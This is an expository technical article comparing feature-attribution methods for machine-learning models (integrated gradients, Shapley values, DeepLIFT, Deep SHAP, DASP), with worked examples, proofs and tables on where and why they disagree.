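The formula also explains the gap in the two-neuron network, where x₂ had a Shapley value of 3/2 and an IG attribution of 1. The slope for x₁ is 0 until x₂ rises past the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, where it jumps to 1. The jump occurs only for x₁ between 1 and 2, so the jumps add up to 1, and they all lie below the diagonal. Therefore B = 1 and A = 0, and the gap is 1/2.

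If the mixed derivative is constant, A equals B because the triangles have equal areas. Ward and colleagues extend this argument to any number of features by pairing each edge route with the route that switches the features in reverse order. The agreement also holds for x₁x₂x₃, whose mixed derivatives are not constant, although they describe it as limited to two-feature products.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* uses the same triangles to prove a converse. Suppose the methods agree for every baseline and every input, so that A = B in every box. When a box is cut into quarters, the triangles in the two quarters on the diagonal cancel, so the integrals over the upper-left and lower-right quarters are equal. Chains of ever smaller boxes then show that the mixed derivative is constant along any downward-sloping line. Two such lines can connect any pair of points, so the mixed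 derivative is constant everywhere. Applying this to each pair of features, with the others fixed, shows that f is the sum of a multilinear and an additive function.

### Agreement for one baseline and one input

A user usually has one baseline and one input in mind, and the two methods can agree there on functions outside this class. Hama and colleagues rescale each feature to a variable zⱼ that is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. They then consider a product over a set u of k features,

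f(z) = Π over j in u of h(zⱼ)

where h can be any differentiable function of one variable, but must be the same for every feature in u. Their Theorem 1 states that both methods give each feature in u

[h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ] / k

and give the other features zero.

The Shapley value gives zero to features outside u, because they have no effect, and equal shares to features inside u, because they are interchangeable. By completeness, these shares sum to h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ. For IG, every zⱼ equals t on the diagonal, so the partial derivative for a feature in u is h'(t)h(t)ᵏ⁻¹. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expression above.

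A corollary extends the result to sums of such products, and each product can have a different h. One of the paper's examples is x₁x₂ + exp(x₁)exp(x₂) + cos(x₁)cos(x₂), with both features going from 0 to 1. The function h can also be continuous and piecewise linear, so the corollary covers products of ReLUs.

The proof uses only symmetry and completeness, so the same reasoning applies to any function whose output stays the same when the features in u swap their z values, provided its gradient exists along almost all of the diagonal. For example, ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) is not multilinear, but both methods give each feature 1/2.

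The function must be symmetric after rescaling, so changing the input can break the symmetry. For f = exp(x₁ + x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both methods give each feature 3.19. If the input is (1, 2) instead, IG gives (6.36, 12.72) and the Shapley values are (7.21, 11.88). This is consistent with the converse theorem, which applies only when the two methods agree for every pair of endpoints.

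Hama and colleagues wanted to use IG as a faster replacement for cohort Shapley, a method that needs only recorded cases and their outputs. Cohort Shapley treats absent features differently, defining a set's value as the average output over recorded cases that resemble the input on the features in the set. Its exact computation grows exponentially with the number of features, while their IG version grows in proportion to the number of cases times the number of features.

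The function they integrate is a ratio of two multilinear functions. They prove that this ratio is close to multilinear over nearly all of the box when the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of cases. This result alone doesn't bound the difference between the attributions, because IG uses only the diagonal, which begins in the small region where the approximation fails. Their experiments give more direct support. On particle-collision data with 16 features, the two versions ranked features by importance almost equally well.

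### The minimum of two features

IG and the Shapley value differ on the minimum of two features, as they did in cost sharing. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the line (α, 3α), the output has slope 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so IG gives (1, 0). The output is 0 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 3), so whichever feature switches second adds the whole output of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

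If the input is (1, 1), the two features are equal along the whole line, so every point on it lies where the minimum function has a kink. The partial derivatives do not exist there, so IG's result depends on how the programmer wrote the function and on the slope the software assigns to a ReLU at exactly 0. The table uses the common convention that this slope is 0.

| Implementation of min(x₁, x₂) | IG at (1, 1) | Shapley value |
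| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| [x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)] / 2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

If the slope at zero were 1, the first two rows would swap their IG attributions. IG normally gives the same answer for every implementation of a function, but this is only guaranteed when the gradient exists at almost every point of the line. The completeness check can't detect the problem, because every row sums to 1.

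IG attributions are also unstable near the tie. IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.001) and (0, 0.999) at (1, 0.999), while the Shapley values change by only 0.0005 each between these two inputs.

### The axioms that separate them

Sundararajan and Najmi note that integrated gradients and the discrete Shapley value both satisfy completeness and linearity, give zero to a feature that the model ignores, and treat interchangeable features equally. Neither is affected by a change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. On sums of multilinear and additive functions, only one method satisfies a similar list of properties, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. On other functions, one more axiom is needed to choose between the two.

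For the Shapley value, this axiom is demand monotonicity. Raising a feature's value must not lower its attribution if the output never falls as that feature increases. IG violates this for min(x₁, x₂). At the input (1, 0.9), it gives x₂ an attribution of 0.9, but raising x₂ to 1.1 reduces the attribution to 0. The same change raises the Shapley value of x₂ from 0.45 to 0.5.

For IG, the axiom is proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value violated this in the cost-sharing example, where the large customer paid less per unit than the small one. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, given some technical conditions, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the shared axioms and demand monotonicity, and IG is the only one that satisfies the shared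 axioms and proportionality.

Another difference, which Ward and colleagues point out, is that nonlinear changes of units leave the Shapley value unchanged but alter IG, because they bend the straight line along which IG integrates. Suppose the value of a square plot of land is x₁x₂², where x₁ is the price per square metre and x₂ is the length of a side, and both go from 0 to 1. IG gives 1/3 to the price and 2/3 to the side. If the model takes the plot's area as its feature instead of the side, the value is a plain product, and IG gives 1/2 to each. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each in both cases. Replacing income with its logarithm is therefore likely to change IG's attributions, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

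### Mixed inputs and decision trees

The practical arguments for IG are that it needs less computation and avoids inputs that mix baseline values with input values. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that mixtures unlike anything in the training data can distort the attributions.

Ward and colleagues tested this with two features and two classes. They drew 300 points around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1), and trained an ensemble of randomised decision trees to predict the class. They explained 20 points from the second class, using all 600 points as baselines and averaging the results. In further runs they added 25, 100 or 200 training points spread evenly over the area, including the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the model otherwise had little data.

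Without the extra points, the Shapley value gave the two features roughly equal attributions. With 100 extra points, it gave the first feature more than twice as much as the second in some cases, and with 200, as much as six times. The straight-line method changed far less. (Because trees have no useful gradients, this was Generalized Integrated Gradients, or GIG, a version of IG that all three researchers had helped to design.)

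The researchers recommend the straight line unless there is a good reason to choose another path, because it usually stays closer to the data. However, the extra points also taught the model more about the outlying regions, so the changes in the Shapley values reflected real changes in the model. The experiment shows that Shapley values depend heavily on regions with little data, but it doesn't show which attributions were more accurate.

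The straight line also passes through unrealistic points when a feature can only be on or off. Ward and colleagues compare this to asking how a sports team would score with half a player added. With such features, the corners are the realistic inputs.

The Shapley value needs only the model's outputs, so it works on decision trees without changes. GIG follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and divides each jump in the output among the features that cross a threshold there. If only one feature crosses, it gets the whole jump. If several cross at once, GIG divides the jump by a Shapley calculation on the outputs around that point.

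For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ > 0.6, and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output doesn't change when the line crosses the x₁ threshold, but jumps to 1 when it crosses the x₂ threshold, so GIG gives (0, 1). The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). If both thresholds were 0.5, the features would cross together and GIG would also give (1/2, 1/2). GIG can recover Shapley values for on/off features in this way, but Ward and colleagues' basic tree algorithm doesn't handle simultaneous crossings. Extending it to do so requires a number of combinations that doubles with each feature that crosses at the same point.

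Feng and colleagues see little advantage in GIG because it simply uses Shapley values at the jumps. They recommend the Shapley value as the more general choice for tabular data, where tree models are common.

### How an interaction builds up

Belahcen and Mussard designed Aumann-SHAP because they think the Shapley value, by splitting an interaction's effect equally, ignores how the interaction develops between the baseline and the input. Suppose a loan applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. If these two changes interact only once the checking account has changed, they argue that the account should receive more than half of the interaction's effect because it enabled the interaction.

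The Shapley value ignores this information, since it uses only the function's values at the corners of the box. But using the diagonal doesn't necessarily give credit to the feature that enables an interaction. In the tree with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, x₁ crosses its threshold first and makes the later jump possible, yet GIG gives all the credit to x₂. IG gives x₂ nearly all the credit on a smooth version of this tree, because it credits whichever feature is changing the output at each point on the path.

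Their simplest illustration, the interaction x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), doesn't distinguish the methods either, because IG also divides it equally. The objection is stronger for features whose intermediate values are meaningful, such as income or blood pressure, than for the checking account in their example.

### Simulations with ReLU networks

A trained network may not satisfy a condition under which IG equals the Shapley value, even when the process that generated its data does. Feng and colleagues tested this on two known functions. For each function, they trained a ReLU network on 10,000 noisy samples. Every feature was drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 2. They computed IG and the Shapley value for 100 random points, with a baseline of 0.5 for every feature.

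The first function was additive:

max(0, x₁) + x₂³ + exp(−2x₃) + 1/(1 + |x₄|) + √|x₅|

Both methods give identical attributions for this function, so any disagreement on the network came from its imperfect fit to the function. Feng and colleagues found differences of about the same order of magnitude for x₁, x₂ and x₃, smaller ones for x₅ and much smaller ones for x₄. They did not consider the differences substantial.

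The second function had interactions:

x₁ + … + x₈ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄² + 2max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5|x₇ + x₈|

Here the methods agreed on x₁ and x₂ for the true function but differed on some of the other features. For the trained network, they also disagreed somewhat on x₁, but the differences overall were not much larger than for the true function. The researchers concluded that the differences were not excessive and that one could choose between the methods by convenience.

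Their histograms show the differences, but not how large they are relative to the attributions. For the true function, we can calculate this exactly. Ignoring signs, the gap for x₃ averages 0.05, which is 5 per cent of the average IG attribution for that feature. For x₅, the gap averages 0.25, or 17 per cent.

The calculation for x₅ needs a correction to the paper. It states that, for max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ its full value whenever x₁ + x₂ > 0. At (1, 3), this rule would give the features 1 and 3, which sum to 4 although the maximum is 3. The correct condition is x₁ > x₂, so IG gives (0, 3). The Shapley value of x₁ is

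[max(x₁, 0) + max(x₁, x₂) − max(x₂, 0)] / 2

which gives (1/2, 5/2) at the same input.

An average can also hide large gaps at individual points. In the second function, when x₅ is 2 and x₆ is 1.9, x₅ has an IG attribution of 4.5 and a Shapley value of 3.1. Swapping the values of x₅ and x₆ reduces the IG attribution to 1.4 but the Shapley value only to 2.8.

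## When DeepLIFT can stand in for Shapley values

To compute Shapley values for neural networks, the SHAP package offers DeepExplainer, which runs a form of DeepLIFT. On the two-neuron network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave (2/3, 4/3), while the Shapley values were (1/2, 3/2). Reporting DeepExplainer's output as Shapley values therefore assumes that DeepLIFT approximates them.

### Where the claim comes from

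Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, recommended DeepLIFT as a very efficient approximation of Shapley values that needs no sampling. However, they wrote that its attributions are exactly the Shapley values only for a linearised version of the network.

For the Rescale rule, we can write that version down. Replace each nonlinearity with the straight line through its baseline point and its actual point. In the two-neuron network, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), this gives h = x₁/2 and y = 2(h + x₂)/3, so

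y = x₁/3 + 2x₂/3

The Shapley values of this linear function at (2, 2) are 2/3 and 4/3, the same values Rescale gives. The function matches the real network at the baseline and at the input, but at the mixed points (2, 0) and (0, 2) it outputs 2/3 and 4/3, where the real network outputs 0 and 1. Shapley values depend on the outputs at those mixed points, so the real network's Shapley values are different.

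Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base the approximation on two assumptions. They start from a different Shapley value, in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. If the features are independent, v(S) becomes a plain average of the output over values of the absent features. If the model is also linear, this average equals the output with the absent features set to their average values, so those values can serve as a single baseline.

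The independence assumption matters when features are correlated. Suppose f = x₁, x₂ always equals x₁, and both average 0. At (1, 1), knowing either feature is enough to predict an output of 1, so conditional Shapley values give each feature 1/2. DeepLIFT gives (1, 0) because the model never uses x₂. Baseline Shapley, the version used here so far, also gives (1, 0), and it is the version that DeepLIFT may approximate.

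With a single fixed baseline, only the assumption that the model is linear remains. The gradient multiplied by the change in input is also exact for a linear model, so this assumption gives no reason to expect DeepLIFT to do well on other models. Shrikumar and colleagues still repeated the claim in the DeepLIFT paper without the condition, describing the method as a fast approximation of the Shapley values.

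### Deep SHAP

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for simple parts of a network. Within each part, it divides each input's Shapley value by that input's change from its baseline to get a multiplier. It then chains these multipliers backward through the network, as DeepLIFT does.

Deep SHAP computes Shapley values exactly for linear steps, max pooling and nonlinearities with one input. A nonlinearity with one input is a game with one player, so that input is credited with the whole change in output. Its multiplier is therefore Δoutput/Δinput, the same as in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. In a network without max pooling, Deep SHAP with a fixed baseline is equivalent to the Rescale rule.

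The proposal changed how credit is shared among the inputs to max pooling. In an example from the paper, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and share $5, one dollar for each correct answer in the best score. Captum's rule, which credits only the largest input, would give the first man all $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the $4 that either could have earned alone, and the first man gets the remaining $1. By sorting the inputs, software can compute these values in time proportional to the square of the number of inputs. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people how to split the money, and their answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT. That supports the Shapley value as a way to share credit for a maximum, but it doesn't test Deep SHAP on a whole network.

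### The error in a single neuron

In the two-neuron network, the outer neuron has a pre-activation of −1 at the baseline. The change in h then adds 1 and the change in x₂ adds 2, so the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2. Rescale divides this increase in proportion to the two changes, giving 2/3 to h and 4/3 to x₂.

The two players in the exact Shapley calculation at this neuron are h and x₂. The neuron outputs 0 when only h changes, 1 when only x₂ changes and 2 when both change, so h gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 3/2.

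Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, explain the difference. Rescale treats the weighted sum and the nonlinearity as two separate functions. It finds the exact Shapley value for the nonlinearity, which has one input, then divides that value among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions to the sum. Each step is exact by itself, but the combined result can differ from the neuron's exact Shapley values when its inputs interact, meaning that one input changes how much difference another makes.

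For a ReLU, a user can check whether this error is possible. Let z' be the neuron's baseline pre-activation, P the sum of the positive changes it receives and Q the sum of the negative ones. Across all mixes of baseline and actual inputs, the pre-activation stays between z' + Q and z' + P. If that range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is linear on every mix and Rescale gives the neuron's exact Shapley values. In the example the range runs from −1 to 2, so an error is possible. The same range could also occur without an error, because if the only changes were two equal ones, both methods would give them equal shares.

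On a single neuron or a single hidden layer with a linear output, Rescale equals IG, so its error is the difference between IG and the Shapley value. IG and DeepExplainer must therefore agree on such a network if they use the same baselines and explain the raw score, and their agreement is no evidence that either is close to the Shapley values.

### Why chaining exact splits can fail

A natural fix is to use the exact split at each neuron and pass it backward. In the two-neuron network, this gives the true Shapley values. The split at the outer neuron assigns 1/2 to h and 3/2 to x₂, and x₁ receives all of h's share because only x₁ affects h. The result is exact because switching x₁ from its baseline to its input value also switches h from its baseline value to its value at the input, so the game between h and x₂ is the same as the game between x₁ and x₂.

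The repair can fail when a feature reaches the same neuron by several routes. Take

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = ReLU(2x₁ − u)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Here x₁ reaches the outer neuron directly and also through u. The exact split at the outer neuron gives 1.5 to the direct signal and −0.5 to u. Since u needs both features to rise above 0, it passes half of its −0.5 to each.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
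| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact splits, chained backward | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Rescale rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The chained calculation includes a case in which u is 1 while the direct signal from x₁ is still 0. No mix of baseline and input produces this case, because u is 1 only if x₁ has switched. The outer pre-activation would then be −1, and the ReLU would set it to 0. In the four mixes that can occur, the pre-activation is never negative, so Rescale's straight line is correct.

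Chaining can also give the wrong values when several features feed one neuron, even if each feature has only one path to the output. Let s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and f = ReLU(s + x₃ − 2), with every feature going from 0 to 1. The output is 1 only when all three features have switched, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Chaining assigns 1/2 each to s and x₃, then splits the share of s between x₁ and x₂, which gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). This is wrong because chaining uses only the values 0 and 2 for s, although s is 1 when just one of x₁ and x₂ has switched. Rescale happens to give the correct 1/3 to each feature.

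Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) state in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values. More accurate splits at single neurons can therefore make the final attributions better, as in the two-neuron network, or worse, as in these examples.

### RevealCancel as a game with two players

An exact split at a neuron with many inputs is also expensive, because the number of mixes doubles with each input. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule reduces the game to two players. One is the sum of the positive changes, P, and the other is the sum of the negative changes, Q. Write a for the nonlinearity and z for the actual pre-activation, z' + P + Q. If P joins first, it changes the output by a(z' + P) − a(z'). If it joins second, it changes the output by a(z) − a(z' + Q). The average is its Shapley value, and the same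 reasoning applies to Q:

share of P = ½[a(z' + P) − a(z')] + ½[a(z) − a(z' + Q)]

share of Q = ½[a(z' + Q) − a(z')] + ½[a(z) − a(z' + P)]

The shares add up to a(z) − a(z'), so completeness still holds. RevealCancel then divides P's share among the inputs with positive changes, in proportion to those changes, and divides Q's share among the inputs with negative changes in the same way.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the rule for cases such as min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the ReLU receives P = 1 and Q = −3. Its output is 0 in both runs, so Rescale passes nothing back through it, and the direct route from x₁ gives attributions of (1, 0), the same as IG. Under RevealCancel, the two shares are

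share of P = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 1/2

share of Q = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −1/2

The minimum subtracts the ReLU's output, so x₁ gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x₂ gets 0 + 1/2 = 1/2, which are the Shapley values. The positive effect of x₁ and the negative effect of x₂ cancel inside the ReLU, and the rule recovers them by evaluating each without the other.

RevealCancel doesn't help when all the changes have the same sign. On the two-neuron network, the outer neuron receives 1 and 2, both positive, so there is only one player and the result is again (2/3, 4/3).

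Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, describe Rescale and RevealCancel as approximations to Shapley values. Both rules sort a neuron's inputs into groups, find the exact Shapley value of each group and divide it proportionally among the group's inputs. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. It is possible to use more groups or a different threshold between them, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. Splitting the changes of 1 and 2 at their mean, 1.5, would put them in separate groups and give the exact Shapley values, (1/2, 3/2).

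In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues tested the rules on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100). The baseline was zero, and they drew 100 inputs with features between −1,000 and 1,000. A variant called RevealCancelMean came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. A single input in that range shows how large the errors can be:

| Method | x₁ = 600 | x₂ = 200 | x₃ = −400 | x₄ = −300 |
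| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescale | 600 | 200 | −400 | −300 |
| RevealCancel | 375 | 125 | −229 | −171 |
| Shapley values | 400 | 150 | −250 | −200 |

Every row sums to 100. The neuron is on at both the baseline and the input, so Rescale uses a slope of 1. But the negative features alone would switch the neuron off, so in orders that add them first, part of their change has no effect. Rescale doesn't account for this, and all four of its attributions are too large in magnitude. The average error per feature is 125 for Rescale and 25 for RevealCancel.

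### Two patterns in simulated DNA

The minimum of two features resembles a common task in genetics, where a response occurs only if two signals are present. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated such a task with GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins that each bind to a characteristic short DNA pattern. They generated sequences of 200 random letters and inserted up to three copies of a pattern. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned three tasks: detecting both patterns, detecting GATA1's and detecting TAL1's.

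When the task is to detect two patterns together, a good method should give both positive attributions. In some sequences that contained both patterns, gradient times input, IG and Rescale gave strong matches to the TAL1 pattern a total attribution of zero or less. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer eliminated these errors.

Using RevealCancel on the convolutional layers as well made the attributions noisier, so the researchers preferred Rescale there. Convolutional neurons detect patterns, and an input too weak to switch one on may be only noise. For example, suppose a ReLU with a baseline pre-activation of −1 receives P = 3 and Q = −2.5. Its pre-activation rises only to −0.5, so the neuron stays off and Rescale passes back nothing. RevealCancel passes back 1 to the positive inputs and −1 to the negative ones, because the positive inputs alone would have switched the neuron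 on.

But 1 and −1 are the correct Shapley values for those two players. Preferring Rescale here means ignoring what the neuron would have done on other mixes. That may be sensible for finding patterns, but it doesn't make Rescale closer to the Shapley value.

On MNIST the researchers found no such benefit. In their pixel-erasing test, RevealCancel did best of the backward-pass methods, and using Rescale on some layers lowered the score. Lundberg and Lee repeated the test on 20 images and concluded that better Shapley estimates lead to better choices of pixels to erase. However, they used sampled Shapley values to explain the model's final output and DeepLIFT to explain a normalised version of the layer before it, which could account for some of the difference.

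### Tests against Shapley values

Ancona and colleagues made the most direct comparison and also introduced an alternative, DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation), which avoids listing every set of features. To estimate the Shapley value of feature i, suppose a random set of k other features has switched to its input values. Each weighted sum in the first layer is then random, and DASP approximates its distribution with a normal distribution. It passes the means and variances through the layers, once with feature i at its baseline and once at its input value. The difference between the two mean outputs estimates the feature's average contribution to sets of size k. When features switch in a random order, the set that switches before feature i is equally likely to have any size from 0 to d − 1, so averaging over sizes estimates the Shapley value. The number of evaluations is proportional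 to d² if DASP tries every size for every feature, and smaller if it uses only some of the sizes.

They compared DASP with IG, occlusion, both DeepLIFT rules and two sampling methods on three networks.

| Task | Features | Inputs tested | Source of the Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | Exact, with 262,144 evaluations per input |
| Patterns in simulated DNA | 200 | 50 | About 800,000 sampling iterations per input |
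| MNIST digits | 784 | 50 | Sampling, with about 6 million evaluations |

On all three tasks, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than IG, occlusion or DeepLIFT. Sampling was more accurate than DASP only with many more evaluations. Ancona and colleagues call the backward-pass methods "fast but coarse" approximators. On the DNA task, the best of these methods was the combination Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended, which uses Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected one. This fits the finding that a more exact split at every neuron doesn't always improve the final result.

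The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise classes DeepLIFT as biased, meaning that its error doesn't shrink with more computation, and attributes the bias to the chain rule and the approximations at each neuron. DeepLIFT's advantage is that it takes less computation than DASP, which needs at least as many model evaluations as there are features.

Methods like DASP also have errors. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) introduces SVEHNN, which, like DASP, approximates activations with normal distributions. Its test used 100 synthetic shapes with 16 points each, few enough points to calculate Shapley values exactly.

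| Method | Evaluations per shape | Mean squared error | Rank correlation with exact values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 17 | 16.13 | 0.32 |
| SVEHNN | 512 | 0.044 | 0.69 |
| Sampling | 512 | 0.034 | 0.54 |
| Sampling | 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |
| Exact | 65,538 | 0 | 1 |

The table doesn't include DeepLIFT, but it shows that even a method designed to estimate Shapley values reached a rank correlation of only 0.69. Plain sampling had a smaller squared error for the same amount of computation.

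Other evidence for DeepLIFT is less direct. In 2022 Chen and colleagues extended Deep SHAP to chains of different models, such as a neural network that feeds a set of decision trees. They tested it on a chained digit classifier by erasing the 10 per cent of pixels with the largest positive or negative attributions. Their method changed the prediction about as much as IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and was at least ten times as fast. But this test measures only whether a method finds influential pixels, and two methods can do that equally well while giving those pixels different attributions. In a similar test in 2019, their method scored slightly above two sampling methods that approach the true Shapley values as samples increase. They suspected that the difference came from sampling noise, so the higher score didn't mean that their estimates were closer to the true values.

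They acknowledge the bias and suggest using the method to debug models or find results worth closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they advise running an exact method to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly.

There is little evidence about large networks. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that researchers usually test estimators on very small networks or other kinds of model for which exact Shapley values are feasible to compute, and the results may not carry over to networks used in practice.

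### What averaging over baselines changes

The original Deep SHAP used one baseline, the average of the data. For a nonlinear model, this gives the wrong target. Take f = ReLU(x) at x = 2, with two equally likely baselines, −1 and 1. The output rises by 2 from their average, which is 0. From −1 it also rises by 2, but from 1 it rises by only 1, so the average rise is 1.5.

Chen and colleagues prove that if v(S) is an average over baselines, averaging the Shapley values computed for each baseline gives the correct Shapley values. This holds because each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the outputs v(S), so averaging before or after computing it gives the same result. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the SHAP package now works this way, with one backward pass per baseline.

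Averaging over baselines addresses the choice of baseline but doesn't remove the error Rescale makes inside each neuron. On the two-neuron network with input (2, 2), Rescale is wrong by 1/6 on each feature when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 1), it matches the Shapley values, which are also (1, 1). Averaging over the two baselines gives (5/6, 7/6) for Rescale and (3/4, 5/4) for the Shapley values, an error of 1/12 on each feature. The error halves here only because Rescale is exact for one of the baselines. In general, the errors from different baselines may cancel or add up, and using more baselines doesn't make the result converge to the Shapley values.

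Bias from the choice of baseline is separate from DeepLIFT's error in estimating the Shapley value for a given baseline. Chen and colleagues show this kind of bias in a classifier of small colour photographs, where a black baseline gave dark regions very little attribution. Averaging over 1,000 random training images as baselines avoided the bias and gave those regions a more sensible share. The black baseline also biases IG and sampled Shapley values.

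### Checking a small set of features

A user can measure DeepLIFT's error against exact Shapley values on their own network by letting only a few features vary. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) does this for larger inputs by choosing 12 features at random and keeping the rest at their original values. The 12 features have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of original and baseline values, which a modern computer can usually run in a few batches.

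The new baseline equals the input except on the 12 chosen features. The user runs the model on every mix of input and baseline values for those features, applies the Shapley formula to the outputs, and then runs DeepLIFT with the same baseline and output. DeepLIFT attributions from an earlier run with the full baseline are not comparable to these Shapley values, because they measure contributions relative to a different baseline.

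The relative error used to compare Rescale with IG can also be measured against the Shapley values. Rescale's error is then 17 per cent on the two-neuron network, 50 per cent on the four-feature ReLU and 100 per cent on the minimum at (1, 3), although it passes the completeness check in all three cases. Repeating the test on several inputs and several sets of 12 features, including those with the highest attributions, helps find cases where features interact.

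The test may still understate the error, because most features stay at their input values and many neurons may never switch. A second run with the other features at their baseline values covers the opposite end of the range.

One can also divide the whole input into a few groups. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) computes exact values for images cut into 16 patches and for film reviews of 14 tokens. But a group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' values. In the three-feature example above, x₁ and x₂ have a combined value of 2/3 as separate players and 1/2 as one group. So when DeepLIFT's attributions are added up within each patch and compared with the patch's Shapley value, the grouping itself can cause an error.

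If the error is too large, the simplest replacement is to sample random orders, because the estimates approach the Shapley values as the number of orders grows. For small networks, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. If a DeepLIFT attribution falls outside these bounds, it is not the Shapley value, and the user can stop the calculation early.

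## Predicting disagreement from Taylor and interaction terms

Gradient times input, IG and the Shapley value are all linear, so each method's attributions for a polynomial are the sums of its attributions for the separate terms. Once we know how each method divides a single term, we can find its attributions for any polynomial by adding, instead of working out each example from scratch as we did in the earlier comparisons.

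### Dividing a product of powers

Take a term with a zero baseline,

T = c × x₁^k₁ × x₂^k₂ × … × x_d^k_d

Let K be the sum of the exponents and s the number of features with an exponent above zero.

Gradient times input attributes kᵢ × T to feature i. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ brings the exponent kᵢ down as a factor and lowers the power of xᵢ by one, and multiplying by xᵢ then restores the power.

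IG gives feature i an attribution of (kᵢ/K) × T. This is because T is positively homogeneous of degree K, and for such functions IG equals gradient times input divided by K.

The Shapley value gives each of the s features in the term T/s, where T is the term's value at the input. The term is zero until all s features have switched from the baseline to their input values, so the last feature to switch adds all of T, and each feature is equally likely to be last.

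Baniecki and colleagues tabulate the results for f = x₁ + x₁x₂². At (2, 3), the interaction term x₁x₂² is 18 and the output is 20.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | At (2, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | x₁ + I | 2I | x₁ + 3I | (20, 36) |
| Integrated gradients | x₁ + I/3 | 2I/3 | x₁ + I | (8, 12) |
| Shapley values | x₁ + I/2 | I/2 | x₁ + I | (11, 9) |

IG ranks x₂ as more important, while the Shapley value ranks x₁ higher.

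Gradient times input agrees with IG only on terms of degree 1. IG and the Shapley value agree on a term when all its features have the same exponent, as in x₁x₂x₃ or x₁²x₂². The more unequal the exponents, the more their attributions differ. For x₁x₂⁹⁹, IG attributes 1 per cent of the term to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half.

The rule also explains why the two methods disagreed on x₁(1 − x₁)x₂. The function expands to x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂, and at (1, 1) the two terms are worth 1 and −1. The Shapley value splits each term equally between the inputs, so each input gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. IG gives x₁ half of the first term and two thirds of the second, a total of 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

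With a nonzero baseline, the same rule applies to powers of the changes δᵢ = xᵢ − x'ᵢ, but the terms are different. For x₁x₂² with baseline (0, 1), substituting x₂ = 1 + δ₂ gives

x₁x₂² = x₁ + 2x₁δ₂ + x₁δ₂²

Only the last term has unequal exponents. At (1, 2) the three terms equal 1, 2 and 1, so x₁'s attribution is 7/3 under IG and 5/2 under the Shapley value, a gap of 1/6. With baseline (0, 0), the gap at the same input is 2/3.

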